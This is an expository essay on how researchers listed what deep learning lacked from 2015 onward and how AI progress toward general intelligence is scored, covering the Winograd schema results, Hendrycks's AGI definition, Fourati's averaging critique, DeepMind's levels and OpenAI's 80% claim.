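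The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a newer panel, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, although the panellists disagreed considerably. All four benchmarks consist of written problems with answers that a computer or an examiner can check, so the finding doesn't show that experts underestimate progress in robotics or toward human-level AI to the same degree.

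## Lists of what deep learning lacked, 2015 to 2022

By 2015 neural networks could label photographs, transcribe speech and play dozens of Atari video games, and several researchers tried to say what they still lacked. Most wanted to add something, such as a better teacher, a child's grasp of objects, explicit symbols or a model of the physical world. Others expected larger networks to acquire many of these abilities on their own.

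### Facebook's school for machines

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, all at Facebook's AI laboratory, required an intelligent machine to communicate in ordinary language and to learn. They wanted it to pick up new concepts from conversation about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. For example, a machine that can add shouldn't find subtraction very hard, just as a child who can add doesn't.

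They proposed to educate the machine, called the Learner, in a simulated world made entirely of text, which they compared to a kindergarten. A simple program called the Teacher would set tasks, and another called the Environment would describe the surroundings. For example, the Learner might have to type commands to cross a grid of cells and reach a pear. It would receive a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a mistake, and rewards would become rarer as the tasks grew longer. Once the Learner had learned how to learn, engineers would connect it to real people and the internet.

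Mikolov and colleagues thought existing methods would fail in this kindergarten because they could not store learned skills in long-term memory and combine them. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) lists both abilities among the roadmap's later requirements, along with several types of learning.

Language models learned mostly from a fixed collection of text, although the roadmap had rejected fixed sets of training examples in favour of interaction. Interaction came at the end of training, when companies paid people to rate the models' answers and trained the models to produce the kind people preferred. This resembles the roadmap's proposal that users should shape the machine's behaviour through rewards. Learning language did not give the models the long-term store of skills, which researchers still list as missing.

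### What children know

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) took its list from research on child development. It appeared in a journal the following year.

- *Intuitive physics* is the knowledge that objects persist, move smoothly and don't pass through each other.
- *Intuitive psychology* is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.
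- *Causal models* explain how the world produces what a person observes, and the first two items are early examples.
- *Compositionality* is the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts.
- *Learning to learn* means using earlier tasks to master a new one faster.

Their evidence included the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's program played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two. Later versions nearly matched the tester but needed just as much practice as the original. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the program would have had to retrain.

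Matthew Botvinick and other DeepMind researchers agreed with much of the list in a published commentary, but they wanted machines to acquire the ingredients through learning, with as little human design as possible. The disagreement was smaller than it looked, because Lake and colleagues had said that their claim did not depend on whether an ingredient was innate, built in or learned. So a network that learns intuitive physics from data would count in favour of their list.

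### Marcus's ten limits

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) suggested that the method might be approaching a wall. He listed ten limits, which he acknowledged overlap, and gave reasons or examples for each.

| Limit | Marcus's reason or example |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People understand "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition; networks need thousands of examples or more |
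| Transfers poorly | A program trained on the game *Breakout* failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
| Handles hierarchy badly | Networks treat a sentence as a string of words, not as clauses inside clauses |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Networks find answers stated in a text but rarely combine them with background knowledge |
| Is opaque | Nobody can read a diagnosis off millions of unlabelled numbers |
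| Ignores prior knowledge | A network learned about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws |
| Confuses cause and correlation | Taller children know more words, but growing doesn't teach vocabulary |
| Assumes a stable world | The rules of Go never change; politics and economies do |
| Is easy to fool | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle |
| Is hard to engineer with | A part that works in one setting carries no guarantee for another |

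Marcus thought many of these problems came from the same weakness, that networks fill in gaps between their training examples but do badly outside the range those examples cover. He had studied this in 1997 by training small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks then handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones, though people would see the rule at once. A network given 15 might answer 14, because every even number in binary ends in 0 and the networks had never had to produce a final 1.

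He recommended keeping deep learning as one tool among many and combining it with others, including symbolic methods. But he thought common-sense questions, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, lay essentially outside its scope. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning. Language models now answer such questions easily, so he was wrong to place them outside the method's scope.

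### Russell's breakthroughs and LeCun's six modules

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, named four major breakthroughs that machines still needed: a real understanding of language, a way to accumulate concepts and theories instead of starting from scratch, the ability to invent useful high-level actions, and control over their own thinking. High-level actions matter because they make it possible to plan something like a trip to a conference without planning each muscle movement.

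Russell refused to turn this list into a date. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he recalls that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy. Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day. The story is a good reason not to assume that several missing breakthroughs will take several decades, but it doesn't make an early date more likely, since many problems have taken centuries to solve.

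In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design as well as a list of what was missing. He observed that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems were still less reliable after enormous amounts of training. He thought the difference might be a *world model*, an internal model of how things work that lets people predict a skid without experiencing one.

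His design has six modules. Suppose a car is approaching a bend in the snow.

1. The *perception* module estimates the car's speed and the state of the road.
2. The *actor* proposes a series of actions, such as turning without braking.
3. The *world model* predicts that the car will slide off the road.
4. The *cost* module gives this outcome a bad score, and the actor adjusts its proposal until the predicted score improves.
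5. The car carries out only the first action, and the process starts again.

A *short-term memory* keeps track of the actual and predicted situations, and a *configurator* adapts the other modules to the task. The world model would learn mainly from video. It would predict a simplified description rather than every pixel, so it could track other cars and ignore the leaves on the trees.

Yann LeCun's proposed architecture was more specific than most roadmaps, but important parts were missing. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), researchers still had to work out how to build and train the configurator, and training world models could be the main challenge for decades.

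LeCun was also too confident about the limits of learning from text. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that the things on a table move when someone pushes the table. Chatbots trained mainly on text were soon answering correctly when asked what would happen to the things on the table. He could still be right that a robot needs more than text to push the table.

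### Forty limits and little agreement

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 researchers in 2019 and early 2020 to find out why experts disagreed. They worked in machine learning, computer science, psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience. She asked them what might prevent deep learning from producing a system that matched average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. The researchers named 40 limitations in total, and Cremer published the interviews in 2021.

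Some of the 40 limitations overlapped, and there might be others that nobody had named, so Cremer did not treat 40 as the number of problems left. The experts also disagreed about what a limitation implied. When pessimists said that networks lacked a proper grasp of grammar, they meant that a fundamental insight was missing. Some optimists expected deep learning to acquire that grasp anyway, and others didn't think intelligence required it.

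She traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

- whether networks form abstract concepts
- how far their ability to generalise extends
- whether they can build causal explanations
- whether planning emerges from training in complex surroundings
- whether a machine has to act in the real world in order to learn

Even experts who agreed on deep learning's failures disagreed about whether fixing them required a breakthrough. Optimists thought it plausible that researchers already had all the fundamental ideas and mostly needed more computing power. One pessimist called the expectation of continued progress a form of religion. Cremer chose her experts for variety, so her study can't show which view was more common.

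### The case for scaling

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gave the optimists their best-known argument. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claimed that over 70 years, general methods that exploit computing power had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He argued that researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve their systems by building in human knowledge. Then computers become much cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes those systems. One of his examples was chess, where he wrote that Deep Blue's massive search dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

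Sutton directly challenged lists like the one by Lake and colleagues. He argued that the contents of minds are too complex to describe simply, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or other agents, not the ideas themselves. He objected to researchers supplying intuitive physics by hand, but left open whether a machine needs it.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how language models improve with size. They used the *loss*, a penalty that is larger when a model has given a low probability to the word that actually comes next. When data and computing power were not the bottleneck, the loss fell with the number of parameters *N* roughly as follows:

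loss ∝ 1 ÷ *N*^0.076

With ten times as many parameters, the loss falls by about 16%, and with a hundred times as many, by about 30%. Wollowski (2024), in a slide summary of LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lists the amount of training data and the number of training steps as the other main factors. The gains from adding parameters were regular over a more than millionfold range of model sizes, so a company could predict how much a larger model would reduce the loss before paying to train it.

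It could not predict which abilities the lower loss would bring, and some were surprising. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its instructions. When its developers defined the invented word "farduddle" as jumping up and down very fast, GPT-3 used it sensibly in a sentence about a game of tag. Two years earlier, Marcus had said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and nobody had designed one for GPT-3.

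The scaling argument also has limits. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* accepts that deep learning researchers have proved skeptics wrong before, but denies that this record predicts the future. Methods also changed along with scale. GPT-3 used the transformer, a network design from 2017 that relates distant parts of a text to each other. Later models also depended on training with human ratings and, from 2024, on training that rewarded long chains of reasoning that reached correct results. The evidence supports the claim that many listed abilities did not each need a separate breakthrough, but not the claim that no new ideas were needed.

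### The trophy and the suitcase

The Winograd schema challenge is the best case for examining this dispute because its designers wrote down in advance what they thought success would require. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed it in 2010, and he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern published the full version in 2012. They wanted a test that was harder to fake than the Turing test. In their best-known question, the machine is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

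In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" changes to "small", "it" is the suitcase. A program therefore can't succeed by always choosing the nearest noun. The designers also tried to exclude questions that word associations would give away. They rejected a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. People seem to answer by using what they know about objects and containers, and the designers assumed that a machine would have to do the same. Programmers had spent decades entering such knowledge into Cyc.

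*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects machines' scores on the challenge. Except in the first row, the scores come from the same 273 questions. Guessing gives 50%, and people scored 92% in a test that used 143 of the schemas.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six contest entries, on 60 qualifying questions | 58% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
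| 2018 | Custom-built language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| 2019 (May) | Google's BERT, with extra training on similar questions | 72.5% |
| 2019 (November) | Facebook's RoBERTa, with extra training on about 40,000 similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

To test the language models that had no extra training, researchers replaced "it" with "the trophy" in one copy of the sentence and with "the suitcase" in another. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the words in each version and took the more probable version as its answer. The models had no separate store of facts about containers, so whatever they had learned about trophies and suitcases came from predicting words.

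Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about such an outcome in a February 2011 email. He expected engineers to find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably crack the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system in the table.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, concluded that Hofstadter had been right. They wrote that the challenge was an inadequate test of common sense, and that they were wrong to assume machines must solve a task the way people do. They also cited experiments by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the high scores on lenient scoring, flawed questions and knowledge leaked from the training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, existing models' scores dropped significantly.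 *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) likewise compares the challenge to the Turing test, because both have weaknesses that a program can exploit without human-level intelligence.

However, one of the known flaws explains very little. Researchers found that word associations gave away 37 of the 273 questions. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score:

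(37 + 236 ÷ 2) ÷ 273 ≈ 57%

This is about what the best rule-based system achieved. RoBERTa's 246 correct answers included at least 209 of the 236 questions outside those 37, or 89%. Leaked answers are a more serious worry. OpenAI found 132 Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training text, although the model did only slightly worse on questions that had not leaked.

Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as giving free-form answers to questions about a long document, or following spoken or written instructions for a new task. Chatbots now do both every day, though they still make mistakes, so it is hard to dismiss the earlier success as a trick that worked only on pronouns. It was weak evidence of general common sense in 2019, but it turned out to be an early sign of a much broader ability.

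### What became of the items

Winograd schemas test only one item on the lists, and the others have fared differently. Communication in ordinary language is the clearest success. Language models have passed the Turing test, and people now give them instructions for all kinds of work.

Compositionality is harder to score. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni, who co-wrote Facebook's roadmap, trained a fairly standard transformer on a long series of small puzzles with invented words. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did. Lake thus helped to show that a neural network could acquire one of the ingredients on his own list, although it needed special training. In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models solved it with a few discs but failed completely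 with more, even when given the procedure. Critics replied that the full list of moves was too long to write out reliably and that a model could instead write a short program to solve the puzzle. They also found that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

Progress in understanding the physical world has been slower. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model built on LeCun's ideas. After training on more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, with success rates of 65% to 80%. Meta also released IntPhys 2, a test of whether systems notice physically impossible events in videos. People were nearly perfect, but most models scored around 50%, no better than guessing. On another Meta test, CausalVQA, models could often say what had happened in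 a video but were worse at saying what would have happened if something had been different.

Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests of intuitive psychology are broken. Language models can often predict what a character in a story believes, but the group found them much worse at adapting to a partner's behaviour in a game. Whether intuitive psychology counts as solved depends on which of these abilities one requires.

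Two of Marcus's complaints remain justified. In March 2025 Anthropic described a method for tracing the steps inside its model Claude, and said it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against attempts to fool language models, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

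| Item | List | State in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating in ordinary language | Mikolov, Russell | Solved for text | Jones and Bergen, 2026 |
| Storing and building on learned skills | Mikolov, Russell | Open | Hassabis still listed continual learning and memory in April 2026 |
| Intuitive physics | Lake, LeCun | Open | IntPhys 2, 2025 |
| Intuitive psychology | Lake | Disputed | Riemer and colleagues, 2025 |
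| Causal reasoning | Lake, Marcus | Partly solved | CausalVQA, 2025 |
| Compositionality | Lake, Mikolov | Disputed | *The Illusion of Thinking* and replies, 2025 |
| Learning a new task quickly | Lake, Marcus | Partly solved | GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, 2026 |
| World models learned from video | LeCun | Partly solved | V-JEPA 2, 2025 |
| Transparency | Marcus | Partly solved | Anthropic's tracing method, 2025 |
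| Resistance to being fooled | Marcus | Open | Test of 12 defences, 2025 |

Some of these verdicts, especially the one on intuitive physics, may be too harsh, because companies have since replaced the models that researchers tested in 2025. The table also leaves out how much experience a machine needs. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, said that models still generalise dramatically worse than people. Marcus's complaint about data can still apply to a system that masters new games quickly, because its earlier training took far more text than anyone could read.

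The people who wrote the lists have mostly kept to their positions. In July 2025 Marcus argued that he had been vindicated, because the best models now run computer code to solve problems and code is a symbolic tool. This is a fair defence of his recommendation to combine methods, but a weaker defence of his skepticism about networks, since the network itself determines when to use the tool and generates the code. Russell took a middle position in 2023 and described language models as one piece of the puzzle whose exact shape nobody yet knew.

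LeCun has held his position the most firmly. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him in May 2025 as saying that merely scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI: "This is just not going to happen." He left Meta later that year to build world models at his own company and had not changed his mind by September 2026. His claim is about scaling alone, so a system that combined a language model with some new method would not refute it.

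Sutton disagrees with the many supporters of scaling who see language models as a triumph of his bitter lesson. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he objected that the models imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expects machines that learn from experience to overtake them, and he thinks this would repeat the bitter lesson, because researchers would again have relied too long on human knowledge, this time in the form of text.

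## Scoring AI as a percentage of general intelligence, 2023 to 2026

Marcus, LeCun and Sutton kept disagreeing about how far deep learning had come, partly because they had no common scale. In October 2025 Marcus and 32 other researchers proposed one. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the group, which included Erik Brynjolfsson and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. *A Definition of AGI* explains how to score a system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means it matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

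### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

The parts of the score come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Researchers give many different tests to large groups of people and use a statistical method called factor analysis to find scores that tend to rise and fall together. For example, someone who can repeat a string of digits backwards is usually good at other tasks that involve holding information in mind, so psychologists attribute both results to one ability, working memory. CHC puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least loosely.

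Newell based his criteria for a theory of mind on his own view of what minds do, whereas CHC draws on about a century of test results. Hendrycks's group chose ten broad abilities, gave each ten points, and divided those points among narrower abilities.

In general knowledge, a system earns two points for common sense if it correctly answers more than 85% of the questions on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and more than 80% on another about ordinary moral judgements. It may not search the web, and there is no partial credit. Two more points depend on the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take for university credit. A system earns one point for top marks in physics, chemistry or biology, and the other for top marks in a second of these subjects. A system that gets 4 out of 6 for its essays in an exam for postgraduate applicants earns all three points for writing.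 Winograd schemas, once a test of common sense in general, can now earn a system one point for understanding sentences.

Pass marks make the score fairly easy to calculate, but they hide progress above and below them. A system with 84% on the everyday-physics benchmark fails the common-sense test, while one with 99% gets the same credit as one with 86%. Full marks can also overstate what a system knows, since it can earn both science points without knowing any chemistry.

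Hendrycks's group based the score on descriptions of tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so graders can switch to better tests. They also advise graders to rephrase questions, in case a company has trained its model on the answers. This makes the score harder to inflate by cheating, but it relies on graders' judgement, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

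The table gives the points for the two models that Hendrycks's group graded. Each domain has a maximum of ten.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From single letters to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
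| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information afterwards | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
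| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version put GPT-5 at 58%. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published scores don't cover any model released in 2026. The best current systems would probably score above 57%, but nobody can tell how far above without grading them.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. Ten of those points were for sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero in this assessment. At that pace, a model would gain the missing 43 points in another 42 months and reach 100% in early 2029. But GPT-5 gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the missing points, so the past rate can't be used to estimate how long those will take.

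The most striking score of zero is for memory storage. The tests cover things people expect of any colleague, such as remembering the name of someone they met the day before, or laying out a balance sheet by a new standard the office discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks's group compared the deficit to amnesia and called it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

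### How the averaging rule decides the answer

Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, so the total is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, and a high score in mathematics can offset a zero in memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fares Fourati of KAUST, a Saudi university, objects that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because a severe weakness in one limits what a system can do with the others.

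The geometric mean is less forgiving. For two domains, it is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. A machine with 50% in both domains gets 50% by either rule, but a machine with 100% in one and nothing in the other gets 50% by the arithmetic mean and 0% by the geometric mean. For ten domains, one multiplies all the scores and takes the tenth root. With GPT-5's scores as fractions, the product is:

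0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0

The tenth root of zero is zero, so this rule gives GPT-5 a score of 0%, the same as a system that scores zero on everything. To avoid this, Fourati replaces any zero with a millionth. The product is then about 7 billionths, and its tenth root is 0.15, or 15%.

Both rules belong to one family. If *s* stands for a domain's score, then for any number *p* other than zero:

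score = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it depends almost entirely on the weakest domain. Instead of choosing one value, Fourati averaged the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This coherence-based measure gave GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. The GPT-5 figure is based on its earlier total of 58%, and the same calculation with the scores in the table above gives 23%.

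| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Share of domains with at least nine points | 0% | 30% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 23% |
| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by a millionth | 0.2% | 15% |
| Geometric mean, zeros left alone | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 is the same in every row. From the same test results, a company could truthfully announce that the model was more than halfway to AGI, and a critic could put it less than a quarter of the way there.

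Fourati has a good reason for distrusting the arithmetic mean, but his own figure depends heavily on the millionth he substitutes for GPT-5's zero in memory storage. The zero means that GPT-5 earned no points, and nobody measured its memory at a millionth of a person's. Replacing the zero with 1% instead raises the geometric mean from 15% to 39% and the coherence-based measure from 23% to 36%. Fourati says he chose a millionth because it is too small to affect the other scores and keeps the calculation stable. These mathematical reasons don't show that a millionth describes the model better than a hundredth.

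Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 with the same scores except for 30% in memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, to 60%, while the coherence-based measure rises from under 25% to about 54%. He sees this as a strength, since fixing the worst bottleneck should count for more than improving an ability that is already good. It also means that a small share of the tests can greatly change a system's score.

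He supports the stricter figure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark. These scores are close to his 24% and 7%, but this is weak evidence because the designers could have halved the percentage of puzzles solved by choosing harder puzzles.

The strict rules also give strange results for people. By Fourati's formula, a blind person with no points for visual processing and full marks in the other nine domains would score 38%, although blind people do demanding intellectual work. A person who could not form lasting memories would get the same score. Henry Molaison, an American who lost most of that ability after brain surgery in 1953, still did well on intelligence tests but needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. The formula treats all ten domains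 alike, so it can't reflect the great difference between what blindness and amnesia prevent a person from doing.

### Weights, human tests and borrowed abilities

Hendrycks's group made several of these criticisms themselves in *A Definition of AGI*. They admit that other weights could be reasonable and warn that a system could score 90% while amnesia severely limited its usefulness. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total, but most people who repeat the 57% score leave the profile out.

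Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains cover memory. If the group had combined them into one domain and averaged their scores, GPT-5 would have scored 65% across the resulting eight domains. If it had instead kept all ten and counted memory storage three times as heavily as each of the others, GPT-5 would have scored 48%. Psychologists can use CHC to identify which abilities differ from one another in people, but it doesn't determine how much a machine needs each of them.

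It is also uncertain whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a psychologist who sees excellent results in calculus can reasonably expect a functioning memory. GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, a combination that is very rare in people. Ernest Davis's warning about vocational exams also applies here, because a test may leave out an ability that every human candidate has. However, Hendrycks's group cite research in which the abilities of AI systems also rose together, along with the computing power used to train them. This is some reason to expect abilities to be correlated in machines too, though not necessarily in the same pattern as in people.

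The top of the scale is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. To earn all the points for two sciences, two social sciences and two branches of history, a system needs the top Advanced Placement exam mark in each, a mark that often puts a candidate in roughly the best fifth of those who take the exam. The group accept that 100% describes a person highly proficient in everything they test. Many graduates would presumably fall short of that, so a machine could match a typical professional's mind well before it reached 100%. The illustrative questions are also in English and often about American life.

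A more practical disagreement is about tools. Hendrycks's group use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up a weakness. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's prompt to make up for its inability to remember the code from the day before. Letting the model look up documents also makes it invent fewer facts, but doesn't improve its own recall. The group argue that these workarounds are inefficient and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

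Whether tools should count depends on the purpose of the score. People use notebooks and search engines too, and an employer may not care how an assistant remembers an instruction as long as it follows it. A test of which jobs a system can do should therefore allow whatever tools the job allows, while a test meant to find what the system lacks should forbid them. The scoring rules forbid web search for common sense but allow it for current affairs. The choice will matter more for new products. According to 董's article *OpenAI押注Astra*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI designed Astra to work for days or weeks and remember users' corrections. A grader would have to decide whether saved notes earn points for memory storage.

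### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind took a different approach two years before Hendrycks's group. *Levels of AGI*, published in November 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues, compared systems with skilled adults and distinguished how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its scale starts at Level 0, for no AI, and continues as follows.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
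|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Better than about 90% of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, which generates images | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than about 99% | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

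Separating narrow systems from general ones prevents the mistake people made about chess, of counting skill at the game as progress toward general intelligence. Deep Blue reaches Level 4, but only as a narrow system. The levels are also only a ranking, so they don't imply that an expert system is three-fifths of the way to a superhuman one, and they give no percentage to extrapolate.

To reach a given general level, a system has to perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and her colleagues left the hardest part open, because they did not fix the list of tasks or say exactly how many a system must pass. They placed ChatGPT at Level 1 overall, though they thought it might already be competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs. A model like GPT-5, which is excellent at mathematics but has no lasting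 memory, is as hard to place on their scale as on a percentage scale, although using levels makes it harder to hide that difficulty behind a precise-looking number.

In March 2026 DeepMind proposed a way to make some of the missing measurements. It listed ten cognitive faculties, including attention, learning, memory and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Evaluators would give the same tasks to AI systems and a broad sample of adults, then show where each system falls within the human range for each faculty. Systems would be compared with people's actual results instead of pass marks chosen by researchers. This again produces a profile without a total score, and evaluators would still need separate evidence of which gaps keep a system from doing human work.

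### OpenAI's 80 per cent

Mark Chen's figure of 80% for OpenAI, the most widely reported percentage of 2026, came without a profile or any published tests. It comes from Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), the TIME article of 26 August that several outlets summarised. 董 puts only the "80%" in quotation marks. Both 董 and Infobae explain AGI using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but neither directly links Chen's figure to that definition.

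Chen's 80% can't simply be a share of the economically valuable work in the charter's definition. If OpenAI's systems had outperformed people at 80% of that work, the company would already have met the definition, which requires only "most" of it. He must have been measuring something else, such as research problems solved, or giving an overall impression.

His colleagues used other standards in the same interviews. Altman's forecast for the end of the year depended on what he would consider AGI, or, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), on what the company would. He also said he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, and called this "a very AGI-like thing". A system could be able to invent things and still lack several of the other abilities that Hendrycks's group test. Brockman gave his personal view that OpenAI had reached AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered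 the AGI era* also quotes him as saying at Astra's launch that people might one day date AGI's creation to "about this time".

Chen's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Altman's date. OpenAI was ten years and eight months old when TIME published the interviews. If the company had covered 80% of the distance at a steady pace since its founding, the formula used for Hanson's survey gives another two years and eight months, or until the spring of 2029. To finish by the end of 2026, OpenAI would have to progress more than seven times as fast as its average so far. That is possible if progress has sped up sharply, or if the last fifth is easy. But if the 80% is measured from 1950, the same formula gives 19 more years, and Chen is not reported to have said what starting point he used.

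OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a narrower claim to TIME. According to 董, he said that Astra could take a paper or an idea for an experiment, run the experiment in OpenAI's own code and return the results, which had previously taken a human researcher about a week. Because he named a task and the time a person needs for it, outsiders could test the claim if they had access to the code or to a similar project.

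## How many breakthroughs are said to remain, 2023 to 2026

Mark Chen gave his estimate of 80% without listing what made up the other 20%. Lists of missing abilities are easier to check than an estimate like this. Researchers have written many since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and some have also estimated how many breakthroughs remain.

### The list in *Sparks*

The best-known list comes from Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft, who claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. They used AGI to mean systems with broad abilities, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience (quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here*, 2023). They named eight areas in which such a model had to improve. The table shows where these areas reappear in three later lists: the items Hassabis named in 2026, the gaps in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja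 and Hiscott, 2025), and a University of Alabama survey, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026).

| Item in 2023 | The problem | Later lists that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | The model states guesses as firmly as facts | Khoja and Hiscott; Akinrele and colleagues |
| Long-term memory | It keeps nothing from one session to the next | All three |
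| Continual learning | It can't update itself after training | All three |
| Personalisation | It can't adapt to one user or company | Hassabis, as part of continual learning |
| Planning and conceptual leaps | It writes one word after another without looking ahead | Hassabis; Akinrele and colleagues |
| Transparency and consistency | Its explanations and answers can contradict each other | Hassabis; Akinrele and colleagues |
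| Fallacies and irrationality | It repeats human biases from its training text | – |
| Sensitivity to inputs | Small changes of wording change the answer | Hassabis |

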